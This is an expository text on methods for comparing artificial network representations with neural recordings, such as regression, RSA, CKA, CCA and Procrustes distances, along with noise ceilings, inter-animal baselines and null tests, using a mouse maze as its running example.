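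The share of steps that each mouse spent seeking water would be a closer match than visitation entropy for p, which Shilova and colleagues varied in their agents. Models of changing goals can provide this measure. Sheng and colleagues used one to divide the same mice's paths into segments dominated by different intentions, and the boundaries lined up with visits to the port and to the home cage.

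The nine mice that were not thirsty allow another test without new recordings. They spent more time exploring and had no reason to run repeatedly to the port. If exploration organises the latent space, models trained on their paths should score at least as well as those trained on the most exploratory thirsty mice. To keep the comparison fair, the researcher would remove the reward term from the loss for both groups, because the mice that were not thirsty never received water in the maze.

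### From the model to the mouse's brain

To test the prediction about neural activity, researchers would have to record from neural populations in mice running this maze and calculate the same three measures. Mice that sampled the maze more broadly should have smoother and better-ordered neural trajectories. The prior latent state represents a move that has not yet happened, so the closest neural equivalent would be activity just before the mouse leaves a node.

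Earlier recordings make such a relationship plausible. Shilova and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that spatial representations in the hippocampus expand as an animal spends more time exploring, and Guo and colleagues, who found that hippocampal activity gradually settles onto a low-dimensional manifold resembling the environment. These findings describe how activity changes with experience, but they don't test the prediction, which is about how an animal distributes that experience. An experimenter could test it directly by letting one group of mice roam freely while doors confine another group to a few routes, with both groups taking the same number of steps. The experimenter would then open the doors and record both groups on the same paths.

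The recordings would need their own check for heading. A mouse entering the maze faces the opposite way from one leaving through the same corridor, so neurons that respond to heading could separate inward from outward moves without encoding the maze's branching structure. Because the corridors point in different compass directions, the researcher could compare inward and outward moves that share a heading. If the population activity still separates them, heading alone cannot explain the result.

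## Scoring the match between two systems

Shilova and colleagues' measures reduce each system to three numbers, and two systems could share all three even if their states are arranged quite differently. Researchers can also compare the states directly, using several families of scores. The same two systems can match perfectly on one score and poorly on another.

### Preparing the data

The comparison starts from two tables, X and Y, whose rows describe the same conditions in the same order. A condition might be a place in the maze or a moment in a run. X has a column for each of the network's units and Y has a column for each neuron, so the number of columns can differ. The researcher usually subtracts each column's mean so that only differences between conditions count.

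Matching the rows is harder when the animal moves freely. The maze model takes one step per node, whereas a mouse may run through one corridor and pause in the next. One solution is to pair the latent state for each move with the neurons' average firing just before the mouse leaves the node. Dabagia, Kording and Dyer (2022) warn in *Comparing high-dimensional neural recordings by aligning their low-dimensional latent representations* that some scores need an exact correspondence between moments in the two datasets. A network that receives the mouse's own path meets this requirement, but the researcher has to match recordings from two mice by place, because each mouse chooses its own path. Other methods search for the rotation that best overlays one cloud of states on the other, without matched rows. They require similar behaviour in both recordings and a cloud with a distinctive shape, which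 a symmetrical maze may not produce.

Averaging over visits reduces noise but can also mix different states. Aligning averaged trajectories is meaningful only if the average resembles the single trials, as Gosztolai, Peach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretable statistical representations of neural population dynamics and geometry*, an earlier version of the MARBLE paper. If a mouse sometimes passes a junction on its way to water and sometimes while exploring, averaging the two kinds of visit may produce a state that never occurs. The researcher can average each kind separately, or keep the single visits and accept more noise.

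Scores that involve fitting, such as regression scores, need to be tested on held-out data. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses five-fold cross-validation, testing on one fifth of the data at a time. For recordings from a running mouse, researchers should hold out whole runs, because neighbouring time bins are nearly identical. They should also choose the layer and any other settings using only the training data.

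### Predicting neurons by regression

An encoding model predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the entries in the latent state. Ridge regression, a common method, finds the table of weights B that minimises

‖XB − Y‖² + α‖B‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and α sets the penalty on large weights. The score on held-out conditions is

R² = 1 − ‖XB − Y‖² / ‖Y‖².

A perfect prediction gives 1, and predicting each neuron's mean gives 0.

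Without the penalty, the weights can undo any rotation or stretching of the latent states, so neither affects the score. The score also depends on which system is used to predict the other, as Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) emphasise in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*. A network that encodes position, thirst and wall colour could predict neurons that encode only position, but those neurons could not predict the network.

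The penalty makes the network's geometry matter, because a direction with little variance needs large weights to have any effect. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, express the expected error, 1 − R², as a sum over the network's principal components:

E = Σ Wᵢ · [κ² / (1 − γ)] / (pλᵢ + κ)².

Here λᵢ measures the network's variance along component i, Wᵢ is the share of the neurons' variance that lies along that component, and p is the number of training conditions. The constants κ and γ depend on p, the penalty and all the λ values. If λᵢ is large, the error from component i shrinks quickly with more training data. A network therefore scores well if most of the neurons' variance lies along the network's largest components.

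Canatar and colleagues checked the formula on 516 layers from 32 vision networks and on recordings from four visual areas. In the two later areas, V4 and IT, its predictions matched the measured errors with an R² of 0.97. To find out why early layers predict the first visual area (V1) best and late layers predict IT best, they combined the λ values of one layer with the W values of another. For V1, the early layers' λ values lowered the error, and the source of the W values made little difference. For IT, the late layers' W values lowered the error. Because either set of values can lower the error, two networks can predict neural responses with the same R² for different reasons.

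### Comparing distances between conditions

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) involves no fitting. The researcher computes a dissimilarity matrix for each system and correlates the two:

RSA = Spearman(D_X, D_Y),

using each pair of conditions once. The 127 nodes of the maze give 8,001 pairs. Spearman correlation uses only the order of the distances, so a system in which every distance is squared would still match perfectly.

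The choice of distance affects which differences between the systems change the score. Rotating the space does not change Euclidean distance, but it can change correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between two population responses. This is because computing the correlation subtracts each response's mean across neurons, and that mean depends on the axes.

Noise makes ordinary distances too large. Suppose that each of 100 neurons has the same true mean response at every node, with a noise variance of 1 per visit. For two dead ends that the mouse visited twice each, the squared distance between the measured average responses will be about 100 × (½ + ½) = 100. For two junctions with 50 visits each, it will be about 4. Noise alone would make the map appear stretched in the places that the mouse rarely visited.

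Cross-validated distances remove this bias. The researcher splits the visits into two independent halves, computes the average responses a and b for each condition, and multiplies the difference found in one half by the difference found in the other:

d²ᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − aⱼ) Σ⁻¹ (bᵢ − bⱼ)ᵀ / n.

Here n is the number of neurons and Σ is the covariance of their noise, estimated from repeated visits. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to noisy directions. Because the noise in the two halves is unrelated, its contribution averages to zero. In the example, both distances would be about 0. Individual estimates can be negative, and replacing these with zero would bring back some of the bias.

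This version is called the crossnobis distance. In *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated brain-imaging data from one model and tested how often each method ranked that model above a rival. When neighbouring measurements shared noise, RSA identified the correct model more often with crossnobis distances than with ordinary squared distances.

Neither regression nor RSA was consistently better in their simulations of single responses. When the response was a weighted sum of the model's features, regression identified the right model more often than RSA with correlation distance and Spearman correlation, but not more often than RSA with Pearson correlation. When the response was an S-shaped function of a coordinate derived from the distances, RSA with correlation distance did better than regression, but RSA with Euclidean distance did not. In the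 simulated brain-imaging data, fitting weights to the features raised the scores of both the right and wrong models, and did not consistently make them easier to tell apart.

RSA can also miss a variable that accounts for little of the variance. If position dominates the neurons' responses and thirst has a small effect, the distances will mostly reflect position. RSA had low power to detect such variables in simulations by Mahner, Lam and colleagues (*Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, 2026). Their method splits the similarity matrix into separate dimensions, then tests each hypothesis against the dimension that fits it best. It detected the true variables at higher noise levels than RSA did.

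### Kernel alignment and canonical correlation

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares dot products instead of distances. For each system, the researcher multiplies the centred response to every condition by the response to every other. The cosine of the angle between the two resulting tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) runs from 0 to 1. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) report in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* that representational similarity analysis (RSA) becomes equivalent to CKA if it includes an extra centring step. The equivalence does not hold for the rank-based version of RSA.

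Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the network's units and a weighted sum of the neurons that correlate as strongly as possible across conditions. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. With k pairs and correlations ρᵢ, a common score is

CCA = (1/k) Σ ρᵢ².

CCA and CKA differ in how they weight the principal components. Let Mᵢⱼ be the squared overlap between component i of one system and component j of the other, which measures how closely the two vary together across conditions. CCA is proportional to the unweighted sum of these overlaps. CKA weights each overlap by λᵢμⱼ, the product of the two components' variances, so a few large components can dominate the score. When Raju removed only the leading component from a set of representations, their CKA with the originals fell to 0.27.

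CCA has the opposite weakness, since it counts a component made of noise as much as one that encodes position. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) also proved that any score unchanged by all invertible linear transformations becomes useless when a system has at least as many independent units as there are conditions. With 600 neurons and 127 nodes, CCA would give a perfect score even if the neurons' activity were random. A common remedy, SVCCA, keeps only the leading components of each system before running CCA, but the result then depends on how many the researcher keeps.

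### Rotating one system or pairing its units

Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after the best rotation or reflection of one system onto the other:

d = min ‖X − YQ‖,

where the minimum is over all matrices Q that preserve distances. If the systems have different numbers of units, the researcher can add columns of zeros to the smaller one. The distance depends on the overall size of the responses, so many researchers use the angle instead:

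θ = arccos(max ⟨X, YQ⟩ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)),

where ⟨X, YQ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the results.

Williams and colleagues recommend measures that satisfy the triangle inequality for comparing many systems at once. Under such a measure, if two mice are both close to the same network, they cannot be far from each other. Clustering methods often rely on this property. The usual dissimilarities based on RSA, CKA and CCA can violate it, though some adjustments fix this.

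One-to-one matching is stricter. It allows the researcher to reorder the units but not to combine them:

d = min ‖X − YΠ‖,

where Π ranges over all reorderings. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) extends the idea to systems of different sizes. This kind of score is useful if the question is about individual cells, for example whether a network contains grid-like units or only spreads the same information across units with no clear pattern. A population can lose all of its grid-like units through a rotation without any change in its Procrustes distance, CKA or Euclidean distances.

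The table shows how each score responds to changes in one of the two systems.

| Score | Reordering the units | Rotation | Scaling all responses equally | Stretching one axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching distance | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Procrustes distance | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Procrustes angle | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| RSA (Euclidean, Spearman) | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
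| CKA | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| Regression without a penalty | Same | Same | Same | Same for the predictor, can change for the target |
| CCA | Same | Same | Same | Same |

### One example, several scores

Suppose three conditions lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) in one system. A second system stretches the first axis fourfold, which puts them at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2).

| Pair of conditions | Distance in the first system | Distance in the second system |
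|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1 | 4 |
| First and third | 2 | 2 |
| Second and third | 2.24 | 4.47 |

The ranks of the distances are 1, 2, 3 in the first system and 2, 1, 3 in the second, so their Spearman correlation is 0.5. Linear regression predicts either system perfectly from the other by multiplying or dividing the first coordinate by four. The other scores are equal to one of these two or fall between them.

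| Score | Value | What a high match means |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, R² | 1 | Weighted sums of one system's units reproduce the other system's activity |
| CCA | 1 | The two systems contain the same variables, whatever their variances |
| RSA, Spearman | 0.5 | The same pairs of conditions are close together or far apart |
| CKA | 0.64 | The patterns with the most variance are the same |
| Procrustes angle | 31° (0° is a perfect match) | One arrangement is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other |
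| One-to-one matching, average correlation | 1 | Individual units respond alike |

The last score is perfect because stretching an axis does not change how well its unit correlates with its partner. If the researcher rotates the second system by 45 degrees, the average correlation of the best pairing falls to 0.47 and every other value in the table stays the same. Scores also depend on details within one family. The RSA score would be −0.16 with Pearson instead of Spearman correlation.

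The perfect regression score means little with only three conditions, because a linear map with an intercept can turn any triangle into any other. A fourth condition allows a test that the regression could fail. If this condition lies at (1, 2) in the first system, a regression fitted to the other three predicts (4, 2) in the second. If that prediction is correct, the rank correlation of the distances is still 0.5.

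The gap between regression R² and CKA can be much wider in more dimensions. If 100 axes have equal variance and the second system stretches one of them enormously, R² stays at 1 but CKA falls to about 0.1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can approach zero while R² is 1. However, a CKA close to 1 guarantees a high R² and a close Procrustes match.

Researchers disagree about whether a score should ignore stretching. One argument for ignoring it is that the next layer can undo any stretch by adjusting its weights, so the stretch need not affect what the network does. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is sensitive to scale, and that networks trained from different random starts develop similar large components. In their tests, CKA reliably identified corresponding layers in such networks, but CCA did not.

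The first argument is stronger for a behaviour-fitted model, because refits that predict the animal equally well can differ by an arbitrary stretch of their latent states, which could by itself lower the RSA score. The scale of an agent's latent states is at least a reproducible product of training if several random seeds agree on it.

These scores are also linked to what another brain area could read out. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised systems sets upper and lower bounds on how much their linear readouts differ, on average over many possible tasks. The average may not apply to the one task the animal performs.

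### How dimension and sample size bias regression

A regression with enough predictors can fit noise. If the predictors are random and the researcher tests on the same conditions used for fitting, the expected R² is the number of predictors divided by one less than the number of conditions. With 127 nodes as the conditions, the expected R² is 64/126, or 0.51, for random predictors as numerous as the 64 numbers in the maze model's memory, and 0.13 for as many as the 16 in its latent state. Comparing the scores of the memory and the latent state might therefore suggest that the memory resembles the brain more, when the difference could come entirely from its size.

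Testing on held-out conditions removes this advantage, but larger sets of features may still score higher because they contain more useful information. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) predicted the brain activity of 66 people from descriptions of the films they watched. Increasing the description features from 64 to 128 dimensions substantially raised the average R², and the features then predicted activity significantly across most of the cortex. A map of where the brain "represents" the description would therefore depend on the number of dimensions the researcher chose.

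In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), scores for one vision network rose quickly as the number of randomly projected features increased, then levelled off at the full network's score at about 30,000 to 50,000 features. High dimension alone also does not ensure a good score. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), random features of language with high intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity poorly. The paper's explanation is that rich features of language both raise a layer's dimension and help to predict brain activity.

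A researcher can compare networks of different sizes by reducing them to the same number of components, choosing the penalty for each network separately within the training data, and plotting the score against the number of components. If one network scores higher at every number of components, having more features does not fully explain its lead.

### Two opposite biases in kernel scores

Having few conditions pushes ordinary CKA up. For two unrelated random systems with Q₁ and Q₂ units and P conditions, its value is approximately

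1 / √[(1 + P/Q₁)(1 + P/Q₂)].

With 127 nodes, 64 units and 600 neurons, this is 0.53. The bias arises because each table of dot products includes every condition's product with itself. These diagonal entries are large in any system, so the two tables resemble each other even if nothing else matches.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that ordinary centered kernel alignment (CKA) can be misleading with real data. They compared two vision networks with brain recordings of people looking at images. Shuffling the images, so that the brain responses no longer matched the pictures given to the networks, lowered ordinary CKA only slightly for fMRI (which tracks blood flow) and not at all for MEG (which detects magnetic fields). A corrected version of CKA was zero for the shuffled data.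 With the images in the correct order, it was slightly above zero for fMRI and still zero for MEG.

The correction sets the diagonals to zero. Calling the resulting tables K and L, it replaces the numerator of CKA, up to a constant, with

[tr(KL) + S(K)S(L) / ((P − 1)(P − 2)) − 2S(KL) / (P − 2)] / [P(P − 3)],

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and S is the sum of all the entries. The two terms under the square root in the denominator change in the same way.

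Recording few neurons has the opposite effect, and this correction does not remove it. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, calculated that sampling Q neurons from a population with a participation ratio of γ multiplies the corrected CKA by roughly

1 / √[1 + (γ − 1)/Q].

If γ is 100, a network that perfectly matches the whole population would score only 0.58 against 50 recorded neurons and 0.93 against 600. If the researcher samples both systems, a second factor of this kind applies.

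The corrected score is zero for random data, which Murphy and colleagues took as a sign that the number of neurons no longer mattered. Chun and colleagues explain that this does not follow, because a true value of zero stays zero when multiplied by any factor, so the effect of neuron number appears only when the systems do match.

Their estimator also excludes the products of each neuron with itself. They tested it by splitting the electrodes in one area of a monkey's brain into two groups, which should match perfectly on average. Ordinary CKA and the version corrected only for conditions fell well short of 1, but the new estimator came close to 1 even with few electrodes. When comparing the two monkeys, it gave about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. When networks were compared with V4 and IT, the older scores were still rising with every available electrode in use. A network could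 therefore appear to match V1 better than IT partly because IT has more dimensions.

Kang and colleagues trace the loss to the principal components. With few neurons, the estimated components point in the wrong directions, and the smaller ones become unreliable first. This lowers both CKA and CCA. Their correction assumes that the variances follow a power law, estimates how quickly they decline, and uses this to estimate the overlaps between the true components. Unlike Chun and colleagues' single number, it shows which components match, but it depends on the power law and can recover only the leading components.

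Procrustes measures also depend on sample size. When Williams and colleagues compared image-processing networks, their rotation-invariant measure was still rising at 10,000 images. Plotting any of these scores against the number of conditions and neurons shows whether it has levelled off, as it does for estimates of dimension. Comparisons between brain regions should use equal numbers of conditions and neurons, although this alone will not equalise the bias in the scores if the regions differ in dimension.

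### Stability across units and distances along the manifold

Even an unbiased score can vary with which neurons happened to be near the electrodes. Raju's split-half test of geometric stability can reveal this risk, but it describes a single system, so a high value is not evidence of a match. Across 2,463 versions of representations from seven fields, Raju compared each version's stability with its CKA to the original. The two were positively correlated (0.75) when the changes did not involve principal components, but negatively correlated (−0.47) when the versions kept different numbers of components. It is sensible to report the stability of the recorded neurons next to the match score.

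All the scores so far treat the space around the points as flat. If the states lie on a sheet curled up like a Swiss roll, two points on neighbouring layers are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet. In *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) propose metric similarity analysis (MSA), which treats the rolled sheet as identical to the same sheet laid flat.

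MSA does not compute the long distances along the sheet. It compares how each system stretches small steps. Let J(p) be the matrix of the rates at which the units' activity changes as the input variables, such as the two coordinates of a location, move away from point p. Then

G(p) = J(p)ᵀJ(p)

gives the length of any small step from p. To compare two systems, the researcher finds the step directions in which the ratio of their squared lengths is largest (λ₁) and smallest (λₘ). The difference at p is

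1 − √(λₘ/λ₁),

and MSA averages this over all points. In the stretched-axis example, if the conditions are samples from a flat sheet, the ratios are 16 and 1 everywhere, so the difference is 1 − ¼ = 0.75.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino trained small networks to classify points on a square. Some started with small weights, which leads a network to learn features of the task. Others started with large weights, which lets a network solve the task while staying close to its random starting state. The two kinds were nearly identical by Procrustes score. MSA showed a clear difference between them relative to the variation between random seeds, because the networks that started with small weights had stretched the square near the boundaries between classes.

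The method cannot detect a difference in scale that is equal in every direction at a point, because such a difference does not change the ratio of λₘ to λ₁. This holds even if the difference varies from place to place. A hippocampal map that magnifies the area around the water port equally in both directions would therefore match one without this magnification. With a single variable, such as position along a track, λₘ and λ₁ are the same number, so any two systems match perfectly. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino allow other ways to compare the matrices, some of which would detect a difference in scale.

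MSA also needs more information than the other scores. The researcher must know the input variables and how activity changes with each of them, which for neurons means fitting a smooth model to densely sampled recordings. This works well in an open arena but is harder in a branching maze, because the set of possible positions is not a smooth surface at the junctions. RSA and CKA need only the responses at the 127 nodes.

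## Ceilings, baselines and null tests

If a network's latent state predicts the activity of a mouse's hippocampal neurons with a correlation of 0.6, that score could be close to the best possible, or the mouse's running speed might predict the activity just as well. To interpret the score, a researcher needs an upper reference based on noise or other animals, and lower references based on simpler explanations.

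### The noise ceiling

Suppose that a neuron's true response varies across the places in a maze with variance σ_s², and that each visit adds independent noise with variance σ_e². The mouse visits every place n times. The researcher splits the visits into two halves, averages each half and correlates the averages across places. The halves share the true response but not the noise, so the expected correlation, called the split-half reliability, is

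r = σ_s² / (σ_s² + 2σ_e²/n).

Averaging all n visits halves the remaining noise variance. This raises the reliability to

R = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_e²/n) = 2r / (1 + r),

which is known as the Spearman-Brown correction. A perfect model predicts the true response exactly, and its correlation with the measured average is √R. This is the noise ceiling for a correlation. For R², the ceiling is R.

With a signal variance of 1, a noise variance of 4 and eight visits, r is 0.5, R is 0.67 and the ceiling for a correlation is 0.82. A model with a correlation of 0.6 reaches 73% of that ceiling. It explains 36% of the variance, which is 54% of the ceiling for R², so percentages of the two ceilings are not interchangeable.

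This ceiling accounts only for noise in the test data, as Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019) point out in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*. Even the true model would fall short of it if the researcher had to estimate the regression weights from limited training data. The ceiling also depends on which neurons the researcher keeps. *MouseNet*, a study of the mouse visual cortex, measured each neuron's reliability by splitting 50 trials into two sets of 25, and found that the ceiling changed with the reliability threshold for including neurons.

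### What another animal can predict

Split-half reliability compares an animal with itself, while inter-animal consistency measures how well one animal's activity predicts another's. The two can differ widely because a mouse can have a highly repeatable map that no other mouse shares. If another mouse's neurons predict the neuron in the example with a correlation of 0.5, the model that scored 0.6 predicts it better than the other mouse does, but is still well below the noise ceiling. Part of the remaining gap may be peculiar to the mouse the neuron came from. We wouldn't expect an agent trained on the task to predict that part, but a model fitted to that mouse's behaviour might.

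Noise in both animals' data lowers the measured consistency between them. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) correct for this by dividing the score by the square root of the product of two reliabilities. For RSA, these are the reliabilities of the two animals' dissimilarity matrices.

The score and the reliabilities must be estimated for the same amount of data. Feather and colleagues compute the score from half the trials but use the Spearman-Brown correction to raise the reliabilities to their expected values for all the trials, which makes the normalized score too low. Two animals with identical geometry and split-half reliabilities of 0.5 would score 0.75 instead of 1. A noise-free model with the same geometry would score 0.87, so it would appear to match each animal better than the animals match each other.

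### Similar activity in different animals

Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, measured how similar neural activity is across animals making the same movements. Three monkeys moved a handle from a central position to one of eight targets. Four mice reached for a joystick in one of two positions and pulled it. The researchers recorded from the motor cortex in both species, and in the mice also from the dorsolateral striatum, a region beneath the cortex.

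The researchers reduced each session to ten principal components, which explained about 60% of the variance. They then paired sessions from different animals, matched the trials by target, and used CCA to align the two sets of trajectories. The score was the average of the four highest canonical correlations.

Across 126 pairs of monkey sessions, the scores were nearly as high as those from two sets of trials in a single session. This reference was demanding because it was the 99th percentile of 1,000 random splits. The scores were far above those from randomly chosen stretches of the recordings. A decoder trained on one monkey's aligned activity predicted another monkey's hand path almost as well as a decoder trained on the second monkey. Motor cortex scores were lower in the 13 pairs of mouse sessions, which Safaie and colleagues attribute to the mice's less consistent movements. Scores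 in the mice's striatum were about as high as in their motor cortex.

The result also held while monkeys were planning a reach but not yet moving, so feedback from the moving arm cannot fully explain it. In a less structured task, the researchers matched as many as 29 kinds of reach between monkeys. The activity still aligned, but shuffling the kinds of reach weakened the alignment. Activity was less similar between two related tasks in a single monkey than between different monkeys performing the same task.

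Safaie and colleagues say they aligned "latent dynamics", but CCA compares trajectories, not the rule that generates them. It also ignores variance, so the animals' geometries could differ more than these scores suggest.

Safaie and colleagues trained recurrent networks to make the monkeys' reaches, to test whether similar behaviour is enough to produce similar activity. They penalised some networks when their activity correlated with that of a network already trained. These networks made nearly the same reaches with less similar activity. Safaie and colleagues conclude that the similarity between animals reflects circuit constraints that members of a species share. However, the networks trained without the penalty had more similar activity, even though they started from different random weights. A common task and architecture may therefore account for some of the similarity without any shared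 ancestry.

### The NeuroAI Turing test

Feather and colleagues propose that a model should match a brain as well as another animal's brain does. The researcher chooses a measure of distance, then computes it between every pair of animals and between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger. A model of a whole organism must also behave like that organism.

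According to Feather and colleagues, models reach about 90% of inter-animal consistency in mouse visual cortex and macaque inferior temporal cortex. They come close to it in rodent medial entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are found, but fall far below it in primate dorsomedial frontal cortex.

With few animals, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that the model resembles them. Three animals give three distances between animals and three between the model and an animal. A rank-sum test on these six distances cannot produce a two-sided p-value below 0.1, so even a very poor model would pass at the usual threshold of 0.05, and only the comparison of averages could reject it.

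Poor data also make the test easier by lowering inter-animal consistency. Feather and colleagues reply that this is a limitation of the dataset, and that researchers should plot consistency against the number of neurons and stimuli to see whether it is still rising. A model may also score higher than individual animals because it resembles the average animal, without any one animal's quirks.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. Under regression, the best models matched or beat the consistency between pairs of people in almost every visual region. But this was an easy standard, and predicting each person from the average of the other nine gave a substantially higher one. Many quite different models also had scores too close to separate.

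They therefore also tested how well each model's match to one region carries over to others. One person's primary visual cortex predicts another person's primary visual cortex well and other regions to varying degrees, and this pattern is stable across people. A model of the region should reproduce the pattern, but none of the 47 models did so as well as another brain. The V-JEPA 2 models, which had the highest ordinary scores, reproduced the patterns of most regions poorly.

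Another worry is that researchers will optimise models for the test at the expense of understanding the brain. Feather and colleagues reply that the test is not tied to a single measure, but this means a researcher could pick a measure that a favoured model passes. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the strictest kind of mapping that still predicts one animal's neural activity from another's as accurately as possible. In recordings from 31 mice, matching individual neurons was too strict to predict well between animals. Linear regression did better, and a version that allowed for the nonlinear step between a neuron's input and its firing rate did better still.

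Thobani and colleagues also map in both directions between model and brain, since the neural responses of any two animals should predict each other. In human brain scans, several models scored almost the same when used to predict the brain, but their scores differed clearly when the brain was used to predict them. A model with many features that the brain lacks can score well in the first direction but not in the second.

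### Baselines

The researcher also has to run simpler predictors through the same analysis, because passing a test against other animals does not show why the model matches.

| Baseline | Explanation that it rules out if the model scores higher |
|---|---|
| The same network with random weights | The architecture and inputs produce the match without any learning |
| The raw inputs, such as the current node and action | The neurons and the model both simply reflect the input |
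| Measured movement, such as speed, heading and posture | The neurons follow movements that the latent state also encodes |
| The same network trained on a different objective | Any training on these data would produce the match |
| Random features with the same smoothness and dimension | Slow change or a large number of features is enough |
| The average time course across all conditions | The match reflects only what happens on every trial |

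The movement baseline should include recent movements and nonlinear combinations of them. Otherwise a latent state could outperform the baseline only because it summarises the mouse's movements more flexibly. For a predictive agent, a suitable alternative objective is to reproduce the current observation, as in one of Recanatesi and colleagues' networks.

Strict baselines can remove an apparent match. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, compared features from language models with brain recordings of people listening to speech or watching films. The model features beat a baseline of simple nuisance variables in 196 of 414 comparisons, but in none of these did they also beat the best of eight tougher controls. The controls that most often performed best included random features of the same dimension and model features shifted in time. The method did detect a signal that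 Jia had planted in simulated data, so it could give a positive result.

Requiring a model to beat the best of eight controls is a strict test, because noise will raise some of the controls' scores. One of Jia's controls swaps the labels of the model's layers. A model that loses to this control may still predict the brain better than random features do, but the expected layer doesn't stand out.

### Shuffling only the structure in question

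A null test compares the real score with scores from data in which the researcher has destroyed the relationship of interest. If 999 shuffles all score lower than the real data, the p-value is 1/1,000. The result depends on what else the shuffle destroys. Scrambling the time bins of a recording removes its smoothness as well as its relationship to the model. Two unrelated smooth signals can correlate strongly by chance, so almost any smooth model could beat that null. Shifting the whole recording in time, with the end wrapped round to the start, keeps the smoothness and breaks only the recording's alignment with the model. But if the animal runs regular laps, a shift of one lap would restore much of the match.

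For RSA, the researcher shuffles the condition labels, which reorders the rows and columns of one dissimilarity matrix in the same way. Shuffling the maze's 8,001 distances separately would treat them as independent, even though each place contributes to 126 of them.

Shuffling all the place names tests whether the model and the neurons share any spatial arrangement. To test whether they share more than the maze's branching, the researcher can toss a coin at each of the 63 junctions to decide whether to swap the names of the places beyond its two arms. These swaps leave every path distance unchanged, so a model whose distances depend only on path length will score the same after any of them. A real score well above the shuffled ones would show that the match also involves particular places, such as the water port.

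Tensor maximum entropy, a method by Elsayed and Cunningham, generates surrogate recordings that preserve the averages and the covariances across time, neurons and conditions but are otherwise random. Safaie and colleagues found that these surrogates aligned significantly less well than the real recordings.

Such tests lose power with few neurons. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports that rotations in neural activity exceeded those in the surrogates, but not after the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the number of muscle and movement signals. A non-significant result from a small recording may therefore be due to the number of neurons.

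### Correcting for many layers and models

If a researcher tests 20 unrelated layers at a threshold of 0.05, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 64%. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests (giving 0.0025) solves this but is too strict when the layers resemble one another. A better method is to record the highest score across all layers and models after each shuffle, and compare the real highest score with these. The shuffled data then go through the same search for a best score as the real data.

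Höfling and colleagues examined up to 15 layers in each of 47 models, or up to 705 candidates per brain region. They picked each model's best layer on one set of videos and reported its score on another. Feather and colleagues' formula instead takes the highest test score among a model's layers. The other animal contributes only one region, so the model has more chances to score well by luck.

### Optimising data towards a high score

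A model whose score passes these checks may still not encode what the animal needs for its task. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They started with random numbers in the same format as a neural recording and repeatedly adjusted them to raise their similarity score with the recording. As the score rose, they tested how well a linear decoder could read task variables from the synthetic data. The recordings came from five experiments with monkeys. In two of these, a cue told the monkey whether to judge the colour or the motion of moving dots, and the decoder had to identify which cue the monkey had received.

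Decoding came 90% of the way from chance to the accuracy achieved with the real neurons at different scores on different similarity measures. In one of the two dot experiments, these scores ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1. They also varied between experiments. On a version of the Procrustes angle rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match, the score was about 0.5 in one dot experiment and 0.8 in the other. In the second experiment, CKA and ordinary regression without held-out data came close to 1 while the cue was still harder to decode than from the neurons. Some versions of ridge regression did too, even with held-out data.

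The cause, at least for CKA, is the weight it gives to large components. Cloos and colleagues show that replacing component k of a recording with noise of equal variance lowers its CKA with the original to approximately

(Σλᵢ² − λₖ²) / Σλᵢ²,

where the λ values are the component variances. Suppose that a recording has two components with variances of 10 and 1, and that only the smaller one carries the cue. Replacing it with noise destroys all information about the cue, but CKA is still 0.99. The rescaled Procrustes score falls to 0.73. When Cloos and colleagues optimised two scores at once, they found that a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA in the recording they tested, but a high CKA did not guarantee a high Procrustes score.

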